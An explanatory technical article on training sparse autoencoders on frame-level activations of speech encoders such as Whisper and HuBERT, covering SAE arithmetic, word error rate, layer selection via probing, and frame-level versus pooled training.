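# Training sparse autoencoders on the frame-level activations of speech encoders

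## Speech encoder frames and the sparse autoencoder

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short slice of time. Speech recognisers and many other audio systems build on these vectors, but the numbers in them have no obvious meaning to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers developed the method for language models, hoping each entry would stand for one recognisable thing. In speech, that might be an "m" sound, a laugh, or the moment someone starts talking. Training updates the SAE and leaves the encoder unchanged.

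### From sound to frames

Much of the published work uses either Whisper or HuBERT as the encoder. Whisper is OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes its design and its training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet.

Whisper processes sound in 30-second clips, each containing 480,000 samples (16,000 per second). A 25-millisecond window slides along the clip in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the front end measures the energy in 80 frequency bands and takes the logarithm. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 80 rows and 3,000 columns ("mel" is a pitch scale fitted to human hearing). Two convolution layers follow, each of which combines three neighbouring time steps. The second layer moves forward two steps at a time, so 3,000 columns become 1,500 positions. Each position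 is a frame covering 20 milliseconds, so there are 50 frames per second.

The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between frames, and a small network called an MLP processes each frame separately. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream. Whisper small has 12 encoder layers and keeps 768 numbers per frame, so after any layer the clip is represented by a table of 1,500 rows and 768 columns. Each row is an activation vector, and an SAE usually trains on these vectors.

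A second transformer stack, the decoder, follows the encoder and writes the transcript piece by piece. It receives only the final layer's output from the encoder. Ellena Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, tested how closely words depend on particular frames, using Whisper tiny, the smallest model in the family. Reid replaced the first 50 output frames, one second of sound, with the frames that the encoder produces for an empty input. This removed the first two words from the transcript and left the rest. Replacing half a second of frames later in the clip removed the words "hot questions" from the middle of the sentence. Reid also limited attention to the 75 nearest frames on either side and still got a recognisable transcript, but a limit of 20 left only three words. These demonstrations use one clip, but they give some ground for treating a frame as a description of the sound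 near it.

HuBERT takes the raw waveform as input and has no text decoder. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) describes seven convolution layers that shorten the waveform by a factor of 320, which gives one frame every 20 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. The base model follows these with 12 transformer layers that use 768 numbers per frame. Whisper small's encoder has the same frame rate, number of transformer layers and numbers per frame, so the two are convenient to compare.

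Their training has little in common. HuBERT is pretrained without transcripts. Hsu and colleagues first sorted frames into 100 clusters by simple acoustic measurements, then hid spans of 10 frames and trained the network to predict the hidden frames' cluster labels from the surrounding audio. For a second round, they made 500 new clusters from the sixth-layer activations of the first model. The base model was trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks; the 60,000 hours that some later papers quote apply to the larger HuBERT models. Getting text out of HuBERT requires adding an output layer that scores letters and fine-tuning the model on transcribed speech.

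### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to expect that one can interpret an activation vector in the residual stream by picking one of its coordinates and listening to the sounds that make it large. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Konstantine Sadov (2024) gives the standard argument that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and the model would behave as before. Nothing therefore distinguishes the individual coordinates from other directions in the space.

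The hidden neurons in an MLP are more promising, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Reid listened to the clips that most strongly activated each of the first 50 neurons in one layer of Whisper tiny, and was able to label 40 of them, usually with a speech sound. The labels were less clear-cut at lower levels of activation. One neuron responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and another responded to both "c" and "g".

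Sadov repeated the check and was less sure about the first of these. The sounds resemble one another, so a weak response might only mean a weak match to "j". The negative values troubled Sadov more, because the neuron for "m" had its strongest negative activations on "m" as well. That is hard to reconcile with a simple scale from "absent" to "present".

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones. If only a few features are present at any moment, the overlaps cause little interference. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) adopt this hypothesis for speech encoders in *AudioSAE*. Guta, Yang and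 colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that one activation can carry phonetic content, the speaker's identity and prosody (pitch, loudness and rhythm) at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis because nobody has a list of a speech encoder's true features to compare with.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a vector is a sum of a few overlapping directions, then learning the directions should make it possible to take the sum apart. An SAE attempts this with one hidden layer. For an activation vector $x$ of length $d$ and a dictionary of $m$ features, with $m$ larger than $d$, the encoder computes

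$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $f$ holds one number per feature, and most of those numbers should be zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number by zero. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the squared error small:

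$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2.$$

A toy example with a vector of 4 numbers and 8 features shows the arithmetic. Let $x = (1, 2, 1, 1)$. For simplicity, each feature uses the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and the decoder bias is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Encoder bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
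| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Features 2 and 5 are active. The decoder adds 1 × (0, 1, 0, 0) and 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) to get (1, 2, 1, 1), and the error is zero. The second number in $x$ is 2, and each feature contributes half of it, but a reader couldn't work out that split from the number alone.

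Real activations are less tidy. If the vector changes to (1.2, 2, 1, 0.8), features 1 and 6 also become active, at 0.2 each, bringing the total to four. The reconstruction is (1.3, 2.1, 0.9, 0.9), with a squared error of 0.04. If a rule allows only the two largest features, the reconstruction returns to (1, 2, 1, 1) and the error doubles to 0.08. Using fewer features reduces accuracy, and much of the practical work on SAEs consists of deciding how much accuracy to give up.

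Minimizing squared error alone would not produce a short description, because a dictionary larger than the vector can copy it. Designers therefore also encourage most feature values to be zero. Some add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values (an L1 penalty). Others use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features on each frame, or BatchTopK, which fixes the average number per frame. Aparin and colleagues chose 6,144 features for vectors of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 8, with an average of 50 features active per frame (the L0). The training objective does not reward features for making sense to a person, so every SAE needs checking afterwards.

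### Word error rate

One such check uses the recogniser itself. Because Whisper has a decoder, it can run with the SAE's reconstructions in place of one layer's activations, and anyone can then see what happens to the transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). It counts the smallest number of word substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$) that separate the output from a reference transcript of $N$ words:

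$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose the speaker said "the dog slept on the old log" and the recogniser wrote "the log slept on old log today". It substituted "log" for "dog", left out the second "the" and added "today". That makes three errors against seven reference words, a WER of 43%. Because insertions count as errors, a recogniser that inserts many extra words can score above 100%.

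WER also counts harmless differences in spelling and formatting as errors. Radford and colleagues therefore standardise both texts before counting, which cut the WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk such as a space inside contractions. Two WER figures are comparable only if they were computed after the same standardisation.

### How audio differs from text

An SAE for a language model receives one vector per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Speech doesn't come divided into such units. Hsu and colleagues note that the signal is continuous, that there is no dictionary of sounds to start from, and that the boundaries between sounds are unknown. A frame is a fixed slice of time, 20 milliseconds long, so a 100-millisecond vowel fills five frames. The half second of sound that Reid removed, which contained two words, filled 25.

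Neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Whisper's two convolutions together span five spectrogram columns, so each frame depends on about 65 milliseconds of sound before the first transformer layer and shares about 45 of those with the next frame. HuBERT's convolutions give each frame 25 milliseconds, with an overlap of only 5, but in both models attention then mixes in information from surrounding frames. A million frames therefore contain far fewer than a million independent examples. A feature for a speech sound will tend to fire on several frames in a row, so counting those frames overstates the strength of the evidence.

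Some frames contain no speech. People pause, and Whisper pads shorter recordings to 30 seconds, so a ten-second clip produces 500 frames of recorded audio and 1,000 frames of padding. A dictionary trained on all of these frames will use some of its entries to represent silence, unless whoever prepares the data prevents it.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies music and sound generators, calls audio "inherently dense" compared with text. How far this holds for speech encoders is unclear and may depend on the model. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT that had at least twice as many working features as the original vectors had dimensions. They also tried EnCodec, an audio compression network, but its SAE had about as many working features as dimensions, and they dropped the model from the study.

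Information about a speech sound seems to be spread across many features. Aparin and colleagues took recordings of five speakers pronouncing letters and deleted features in order of their importance for "A". They had to delete 1,152 of the 6,144 features before recognition of the letter almost vanished. For text models, they cite work in which deleting tens of features was enough to remove a concept such as gender or occupation, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

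Features in audio are also harder to label than features in text. A language model can describe a text feature from the passages on which it fires. Aparin and colleagues tried the same approach with an audio captioning model, but for a feature that fired on the syllable "ba", the model produced "a man is speaking". To identify phonetic detail, researchers still have to listen to the audio or align features with phonetic transcripts.

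### SAEs on speech encoders since 2023

Reid's post of September 2023 is the earliest work of this kind on Whisper. Reid did the work under Lee Sharkey's supervision in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Aparin and colleagues credit Sharkey and two co-authors with introducing SAEs for language models. Reid studied neurons and also trained SAEs on the residual stream at two of Whisper tiny's four layers, finding features for sounds such as "r", "n" and "p". The evidence was a handful of features and the clips that activated them most. Reid did not report the reconstruction error or how many features made no sense.

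In November 2024, Sadov released trained SAEs for the smallest and largest Whisper models. One SAE for Whisper tiny had only 200 features for vectors of 384 numbers, so it compressed them, and its features tended to respond to groups of similar sounds, as one would expect. An SAE for Whisper large-v3 had more than 36,000 features, including some that marked the silence before speech and one that fired in pauses where a writer would put a comma. Multiplying that feature by 100 filled the transcript with commas. This is better evidence than a list of matching clips because it shows that the feature affects the decoder's output. Sadov did not search systematically over training settings, and many features in the TopK version for Whisper tiny never fired.

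Academic papers followed in 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (Mariotte, Lebourdais et al., 2025) applied SAEs to pretrained audio models, with singing technique as the test case. In December, *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Parra, 2025) applied an SAE with 4,096 features to a large HuBERT already fine-tuned for speech recognition. Parra trained the SAE on the output of the last layer's MLP, using 762,438 frames from a little over four hours of speech, and aimed for about 3% of features (roughly 120) to be active at a time. Some features fired more for affricates (sounds like "ch") than for other sounds, while others fired across every class of sound.

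*AudioSAE* appeared in February 2026 and was larger in scale than earlier work. Aparin and colleagues trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT base, using about 500 million activation vectors for each SAE, from 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. They released the code and the trained SAEs. They also tested properties that earlier authors had mostly not measured, such as whether a second training run produces the same features.

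Later work applies the features and tests their limits. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses them to detect and reduce cases where Whisper transcribes speech that is not in the audio. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026) compares seven audio encoders and reports that when the sound degrades, Whisper small's vectors keep their overall direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relies on stop firing.

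In October 2026 Guta and colleagues asked whether an SAE could separate what someone says from who is speaking. Using two other encoders, SPEAR and WavLM, they divided the dictionary into a part for speech content and a part for the voice, and trained each on its own labelled tasks. Even so, a classifier could still identify 99.8% of speakers from the content part on SPEAR. When they added a penalty for leaving speaker information there, the figure fell to 6.2% in one version and 0.6% in another, but the error rate for recognising speech sounds from the same features roughly doubled, from under 5% to about 10% and 9% respectively.

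## Choosing which encoder layer to read

A transformer layer has several sites where activation vectors can be collected, and Whisper small has 12 encoder layers. Anyone training an SAE has to choose a site and then a layer. Changing either one later means collecting new activations and training again.

### The site inside the layer

The usual candidates are the residual stream after the layer, the hidden units of the layer's MLP, and the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. Whisper's MLP expands each vector fourfold, applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, to each element, and projects the result back to the original size. In Whisper small, the vector goes from 768 dimensions to 3,072 and back to 768.

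Sadov sorts the sites by whether they have a privileged basis, meaning that the network's arithmetic singles out individual coordinates. The hidden units have one because of GELU, and a two-number example with ReLU shows why. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the results differ, one can't rotate the hidden units and compensate elsewhere. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since the weights around it can absorb a rotation. The MLP's output doesn't have one either, because it is a linear function of the hidden units and is added directly to the stream.

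Sadov also counts attention heads among the sites with a privileged basis, because they contain a softmax. That seems too broad, since the softmax acts on the weights that set how much each frame draws on the others, while the vectors that a head averages pass only through matrices. Trained residual streams, however, sometimes do favour certain coordinates, which Sadov attributes to optimisers that keep separate statistics for each coordinate.

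The MLP's hidden units have a privileged basis, so their neurons provide a baseline for an SAE trained on them. If the SAE's features are no easier to label than the neurons, the SAE has added nothing. The residual stream has no such baseline, but it holds more, because it includes the outputs of all earlier layers and of the current layer's attention. It also needs a smaller SAE. At an expansion factor of 8 on Whisper small, an SAE has 6,144 features on the residual stream, compared with 24,576 on the hidden units.

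The choice of site also determines what substitution can test. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the original vectors works only where the model itself uses those vectors. In the residual stream this is a severe test, because the later layers receive only the reconstruction. Replacing an MLP's output is a weaker test, because that output is added to the stream and everything already there bypasses the SAE. If the transcript is preserved, the MLP may have contributed little, so the test needs a comparison run with the MLP's output fixed at its average. Parra's SAE on the final MLP of a HuBERT model has this limitation, since it describes what that MLP adds and misses anything the earlier layers had already supplied.

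A reconstruction cannot be substituted back into the encoder if no part of the encoder reads the vector being reconstructed. Guta and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by normalising each layer's output and then averaging across layers, but no part of WavLM or SPEAR reads that average. They tested SPEAR by swapping the voice part of the features between 250 pairs of recordings and running separately trained classifiers on the result. In the version with a fixed division of the dictionary, the speaker classifier picked the donor of the voice 98% of the time, and the speech sounds stayed the same in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence about what the reconstructed vectors contain, but it does not show how the encoder uses that information. The average also hides which layer a feature came from.

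For most purposes the residual stream is the better default. The MLP makes sense when the question is what one particular MLP computes.

### Probing each layer

Sadov used a block near the middle of the network, reasoning that each block adds information and may overwrite what earlier blocks wrote, so the best depth is hard to guess. Researchers can compare layers by training a probe on each one. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as the speaker's accent, from one layer's activations while the encoder stays frozen. If a linear probe succeeds, the layer holds that information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Training one probe per layer takes far less compute than training one SAE per layer.

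Mariotte and colleagues used linear probes to compare encoder layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*. They used VocalSet, which has ten hours of recordings of 20 professional singers using ten techniques such as vibrato and trill. They averaged each recording's vectors over time and trained a probe on every layer of four encoders: HuBERT, WavLM (related to HuBERT but trained on more varied audio), MERT (for music) and AST (for tagging sounds of all kinds).

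| Encoder | Selected layer | Accuracy | Other selected layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 3 | 73.0% | 12 | 59.8% |
| WavLM | 1 | 72.5% | 12 | 55.0% |
| MERT | 7 | 76.2% | 4 | 72.5% |
| AST | 12 | 82.0% | 6 | 81.8% |

Layer 12 was a control for HuBERT and WavLM, and using it by default would have lowered accuracy by 13 and 17.5 percentage points, respectively. The choice of layer hardly mattered for AST, since accuracy was stable from layer 3 onwards. HuBERT and WavLM had no singing in their training data, so the exact layers may not carry over to speech.

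In a follow-up experiment, Mariotte and colleagues trained SAEs on the selected layers and used the features to predict 88 acoustic measurements of each recording. In HuBERT's layer 3 and WavLM's layer 1, pitch was among the measurements that the features predicted best. At layer 12, the best-predicted measurements included formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. The kinds of measurement predicted best depended heavily on the layer and only slightly on the sparsity. An SAE trained on the wrong layer may therefore have few useful features for a given property, even if it is carefully tuned.

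### Phonemes, prosody and speaker traits

Four studies from 2026 examined speech models. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues) probed every layer of HuBERT base and of wav2vec 2.0 base, another 12-layer encoder that learns without transcripts. *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (Muthu, Gupta and colleagues) studied Whisper small, using Mandarin recordings of people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes articulation imprecise, and synthetic versions of the same sentences. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues) covered the 32 layers of Whisper large-v3, and *Heard but Not Heeded* tested speaking style in large-v2.

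| Property | Encoder | Layers | Where probes did best | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch | HuBERT base | 12 | 1 | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's range | HuBERT base | 12 | 7, nearly flat | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Word stress | HuBERT base | 12 | 7, nearly flat | Tanibata and colleagues |
| Phoneme identity | HuBERT base | 12 | 9 | Tanibata and colleagues |
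| Phoneme identity | Whisper small | 12 | about 6 onwards | Muthu and colleagues |
| How hard a recording is to transcribe | Whisper small | 12 | deepest layers | Muthu and colleagues |
| Accent | Whisper large-v3 | 32 | 22 | Glazer and colleagues |
| Speaker's gender | Whisper large-v3 | 32 | 25 | Glazer and colleagues |
| Clean or noisy recording | Whisper large-v3 | 32 | 27 | Glazer and colleagues |
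| Category of word meaning | Whisper large-v3 | 32 | last | Glazer and colleagues |
| Speaking style | Whisper large-v2 | 32 | last | *Heard but Not Heeded* |

Papers number encoder layers differently. Muthu and colleagues call the encoder's input "layer 0" and number the transformer layers from 1 to 12. *Heard but Not Heeded* numbers the 32 layers from 0 to 31. Sadov's "block 2" in Whisper tiny is the third of four blocks. Off-by-one errors are easy to make when comparing papers and hard to notice, because neighbouring layers usually give similar results.

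How much a feature's probe score changes between layers matters more than which layer scores highest. In HuBERT, absolute pitch fades with depth. A probe explained 89% of its variance at layer 1 and about 69% at layer 8. Phoneme identity varies much less. Tanibata and colleagues report F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of about 0.68 for the first three layers, 0.75 for layers 7 to 10 and 0.72 for the last two, so reading phoneme features from layer 12 loses little. In wav2vec 2.0 the last layer is a poor choice. Its phoneme F1 is 0.69, against 0.83 at layer 8, and word stress falls from 0.88 to 0.64 in the top two layers. Tanibata and colleagues attribute these drops to the top layers specialising in the training task.

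Whisper small shows no such fall in the phoneme results. The phoneme probe's error rate dropped quickly over the early and middle layers and then levelled off. At layer 12 it was 4% on neutral synthetic speech but 66% on the dysarthric recordings, so the kind of speech made a far larger difference than moving a layer or two would have. The upper layers may retain phoneme information because Whisper is trained with a decoder that relies on the last encoder layer for information about speech sounds.

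This fits the pattern that *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) draws from earlier work on wav2vec 2.0, with acoustic detail in the early layers, phonetic information in the middle, and words and meaning higher up. The pattern is a reasonable starting guess, but the speaker traits in Whisper large-v3 don't follow it. Accent, gender and background noise were all identified best in the upper third of the encoder, although an encoder for transcription might be expected to discard them. Accuracy on speaking style rose from about 51% at layer 0 to 83% at the last layer, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven styles.

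Prosody seems to be available almost everywhere after the first few layers. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) reports how much a classifier's AUC improves when it receives prosody measurements alongside the encoder's vectors. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On Whisper's input, the measurements added 0.040 after a correction for spurious gains. Within a few layers the gain fell to 0.0035, and on wav2vec 2.0 it stayed below 0.003 at every layer, so the vectors there already contained nearly all the information in the measurements that was useful to the classifier.

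A good probe score doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn a good feature. *Heard but Not Heeded* also compares the overall geometry of Whisper's vectors across speaking styles. Every pair of styles scored between 0.92 and 1.00 throughout the encoder, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. A probe can use labels to find a faint direction, but an SAE is trained without labels, and its squared-error loss favors reproducing whatever varies most. If style accounts for very little of the variation, the SAE may not learn a feature for it, even at the layer where the probe does best.

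### Speech, music and sound features by layer

Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer, so they could see how the features change with depth. They assigned a feature to speech, music or environmental sound if it fired clearly more often in that domain than in the others. They measured how often a feature fired both as the share of frames on which it fired and as the share of recordings in which it fired at least once.

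Music features make up roughly 20–28% of Whisper small's features when counted by recording, with the peak around layer 5. By the same count, speech features reach about 13% in the middle layers, then drop to a few percent between layers 6 and 7. When counted by frame, speech features instead rise from about 2% to 3.5% between those two layers. HuBERT has more speech features than Whisper by recording but fewer by frame. Few features in either model are specific to environmental sounds, apparently because most features that fire on these sounds also fire on music.

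Aparin and colleagues interpret the crossover at layer 7 as a shift from features of whole recordings to features of short moments. That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the cut-offs. To count as a speech feature by frame, a feature must fire on a share of speech frames at least 4 percentage points higher than its share of other frames, so a perfect detector for a consonant that fills 3% of speech would fail. The low frame-level shares are therefore not evidence that a layer lacks phonetic features. On layer 12, Aparin and colleagues labelled each feature by the phoneme it usually fired on, and found at least one active feature with the correct label on 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's. This score is lenient because about 50 features are active at once, but it would be hard to reach if phonetic features were rare. The training mix also contributed to the music result,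 since music supplied about 45% of the activations.

For particular vocal sounds, the search by label is more useful. A feature counted as a match if some threshold on its activation separated the labelled recordings from the rest with an F1 above 0.5. Whispered speech had matches in HuBERT's layers 1 to 5, the best at layer 4 with an F1 of 0.6. Laughter had matches in HuBERT's layers 1 to 6 and Whisper's layers 1, 6 and 9, and sighs and sneezes had them in layers 1 to 7 of both encoders. An SAE trained only on layer 12 would have missed these single-feature matches.

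### Predicting hallucination

The case for reading the last layer is strongest when the property concerns Whisper's own output. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, members of the AudioSAE group trained logistic regression classifiers on each encoder layer's raw activations and, separately, on its SAE features. The classifiers predicted which of about 62,000 non-speech clips Whisper would transcribe as speech. In Whisper large-v3, the AUC rose with depth for both inputs and was highest in the final layers. Averaged over all layers, it was 0.77 for the raw activations and 0.80 for the SAE features on the combined test set. In Whisper small, the raw activations did slightly better, 0.76 to 0.74.

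The labels partly explain the rise. A clip counted as a hallucination if it got past Whisper's own filter, which uses the decoder's probability that there is no speech and its average confidence in the words. The decoder computes both from the final encoder layer, so that layer should predict them best. The result is still a good reason to use the last layer when the aim is to change what Whisper transcribes, and the group used that layer.

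### What depth does to a reconstruction error

An SAE never reproduces a vector exactly. Write the reconstruction at layer $l$ as $\hat{x}_l = x_l + e_l$, where $e_l$ is the error, and let $F$ stand for all the encoder layers after $l$. Substitution changes the encoder's final output by

$$F(x_l + e_l) - F(x_l).$$

At the last layer, $F$ is the identity, so the change equals $e_l$. Only the final normalisation and the decoder then act on it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses the same calculation outside speech, where the last layer is also followed only by the output step.

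A reconstruction error introduced at an early layer passes through many later ones. The residual stream carries it forward, each later layer computes its own contribution from the altered vector, and attention spreads the error to other frames. Whether the total error grows or shrinks depends on the network. If each of the 11 layers after layer 1 enlarged the error by 10%, it would end up 2.9 times as large; if each reduced it by 10%, less than a third would remain. An early layer is therefore riskier, but it won't necessarily do worse, especially if its vectors are easier to reconstruct. The only way to tell is to measure the word error rate at each layer.

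The steering experiments in the hallucination paper suggest how much errors introduced at an early layer can hurt transcription. Steering changes selected feature values before decoding them, which adds a deliberate change to the ordinary reconstruction error. On clean audiobook speech, unmodified Whisper small had a word error rate of 3.5%. With the same 25-feature steering setting, the rate was 4.5% at layer 12, 4.1% at layer 11 and 124% at layer 1. The researchers tuned the steering strength on the last layer and reused it elsewhere, so part of the increase at layer 1 may come from a setting that was too strong there.

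A substitution test has to run the SAE's reconstruction through every remaining encoder layer before decoding. Skipping those layers can make the decoder fail even on the original activations, so a bad transcript would not show that the SAE is at fault. Glazer and colleagues sent the original activations from different layers of Whisper large-v3 straight to the decoder, after applying the encoder's final normalisation. Up to about layer 22, the decoder produced mostly empty strings or punctuation. At layer 26, it transcribed a sentence beginning "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Repetition loops began at layer 27, and only layers 31 and 32 gave fluent, correct transcripts.

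### A procedure for choosing

1. Start with the residual stream unless the question concerns one MLP. Write down the numbering convention and, for the last layer, whether the vectors come from before or after the final normalisation.
2. Probe every layer for the property of interest, including the encoder's input as a baseline. Use recordings like those the SAE will see, keep the test speakers out of training unless the property is speaker identity, and choose the layer on a validation set. For something as brief as a phoneme, probe single frames.
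3. Look at the whole curve. If several layers score about the same, prefer the later one, because its reconstruction errors have fewer layers to pass through.
4. Train SAEs on two or three candidates with the same data and settings. One pass through the encoder yields the activations for all of them, and Aparin and colleagues trained all their layers in parallel this way. Then repeat the probe on the SAE features, since the dictionary may have dropped what the raw activations contained. The layers also differ in how many features reappear in a second training run.
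5. Include the last layer whenever transcription matters, even if the probe prefers another. For Whisper small and a property such as laughter, a sensible first set would be layers 1, 6 and 12.

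## Training on frames or on whole-recording averages

A ten-second recording gives 500 activation vectors from the chosen layer. An SAE can train on each of them separately or on their average, the pooled vector. Write $x_t$ for the activation vector of frame $t$ in a recording of $T$ frames. Published work on audio uses three designs:

- Frame training: the SAE encodes and reconstructs every $x_t$, so a recording provides $T$ training examples.
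- Pooled training: the researcher first computes $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t$ and trains the SAE on that, so a recording provides one example.
- Frame training with pooling afterwards: the SAE trains on frames, and the researcher then reduces each feature's $T$ values to one number, such as the maximum, the mean, or the mean over the frames where the value isn't zero.

The last design uses the same SAE as frame training and differs only in the analysis.

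### Why the order matters

The decoder is linear apart from a constant bias, so averaging before or after it gives the same result:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(W_{\text{dec}} f_t + b_{\text{dec}}\right) = W_{\text{dec}}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_t\right) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder doesn't have this property, because it sets weak responses to zero. Suppose a cough feature has the value 4 on 5 frames out of 500 and zero on the rest. Its mean is 20/500, or 0.04. A feature for a breathy voice that stays at 0.5 throughout has a mean of 0.5. The cough feature is easily among the top k on the five cough frames, but its direction has a strength of only 0.04 in the pooled vector, so the encoder will probably set it to zero.

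A pooled SAE could in principle learn encoder weights that amplify the cough, but capturing the cough would barely reduce its squared error. If the feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, leaving out the cough adds 0.0016 to the error on the pooled vector, while leaving out the breathy voice adds 0.25. For a frame SAE, leaving out the cough adds 16 to the error on each of the five frames.

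ReLU alone can have the same effect. Suppose the cough feature's value before ReLU is 4 on the five frames and −1 on the other 495. Applying ReLU to each frame and then averaging gives 0.04. Averaging first gives −0.95, which ReLU turns into zero.

The value of k also means something different in the two designs. With k = 50, a frame SAE can activate a different 50 features on each frame, so it may use many hundreds over ten seconds, while a pooled SAE can activate only 50 for the entire recording.

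### How many examples each design gives

Ten hours of audio yield 1.8 million frames, but only 3,600 pooled vectors if each recording lasts ten seconds. An SAE with 2,048 features on 768-dimensional vectors has about 3.1 million weights, more than the 2.8 million numbers in that pooled training set.

Neighbouring frames are so similar that the frame count overstates how much independent data frame training has. For a trait that belongs to the speaker, the number of speakers matters more than the number of frames or recordings. The singing dataset VocalSet, for example, has 20 singers whether the autoencoder is trained on frames or on whole-recording averages.

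Pooling can still produce a large training set if there is enough audio. The 2,800 hours that Aparin and colleagues used would have given about a million ten-second averages.

### Studies that averaged first

Mariotte and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, averaged activations over time because they were not trying to explain temporal structure. This suited their targets, since a singing technique and a set of summary measurements both describe a whole recording. They checked how many dimensions a linear predictor needs for each acoustic measurement. It needed fewer with SAE features than with the original averaged vectors, and fewer still as they made the SAE sparser, but the predictions didn't get more accurate. This is some evidence that an SAE trained on averages gathers recording-level properties into fewer features, although the comparison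 was with raw averages and not with an SAE trained on frames.

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (March 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues average over the whole recording because, they argue, accent information extends across the entire utterance. They study neural audio codecs, which, unlike Whisper and HuBERT, compress sound into a stream of codes from which a decoder rebuilds the waveform. Their results may therefore not carry over to encoders built for recognising speech.

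Wang and colleagues averaged each recording's codec vectors, trained TopK SAEs on the averages, and trained classifiers to tell North American from British accents. Classifiers trained on the averages reached a macro-F1 (the mean of the two accents' F1 scores) of about 80% for the codecs EnCodec and DAC, 89% for Mimi and 92% for SpeechTokenizer. Classifiers trained on SAE features with k at 5% of the vector length scored between 3 and 23 points lower, depending on the codec and the dictionary width. This gap shrank towards zero once k reached a quarter of the vector length.

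They then gave one classifier only the identities of the active features and another only their strengths, sorted from largest to smallest to remove the identities. In the narrowest dictionary with k at 5%, DAC's score fell by 10 points with identities alone and by 5 with strengths alone. For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, whose training draws on HuBERT and WavLM, scores fell by 7 to 8 points with identities alone and by 24 to 39 with strengths alone.

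The DAC result is hard to reconcile with the idea of accent features, because a sorted list of strengths doesn't identify any feature. Recording conditions might explain part of the result. The speech comes from 11 datasets, and a classifier can still learn to recognise a dataset when the test speakers are kept out of training.

An SAE trained on speaker embeddings gets only one vector per utterance. TitaNet, a speaker recognition network, pools internally and outputs a vector of 192 numbers. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, trained SAEs on about 1.1 million of these vectors, taken from customer support calls by roughly 29,000 speakers. Each vector covers four to eight seconds, so the set represents between 1,200 and 2,400 hours of audio, whereas a frame-level SAE would get as many examples from about six hours.

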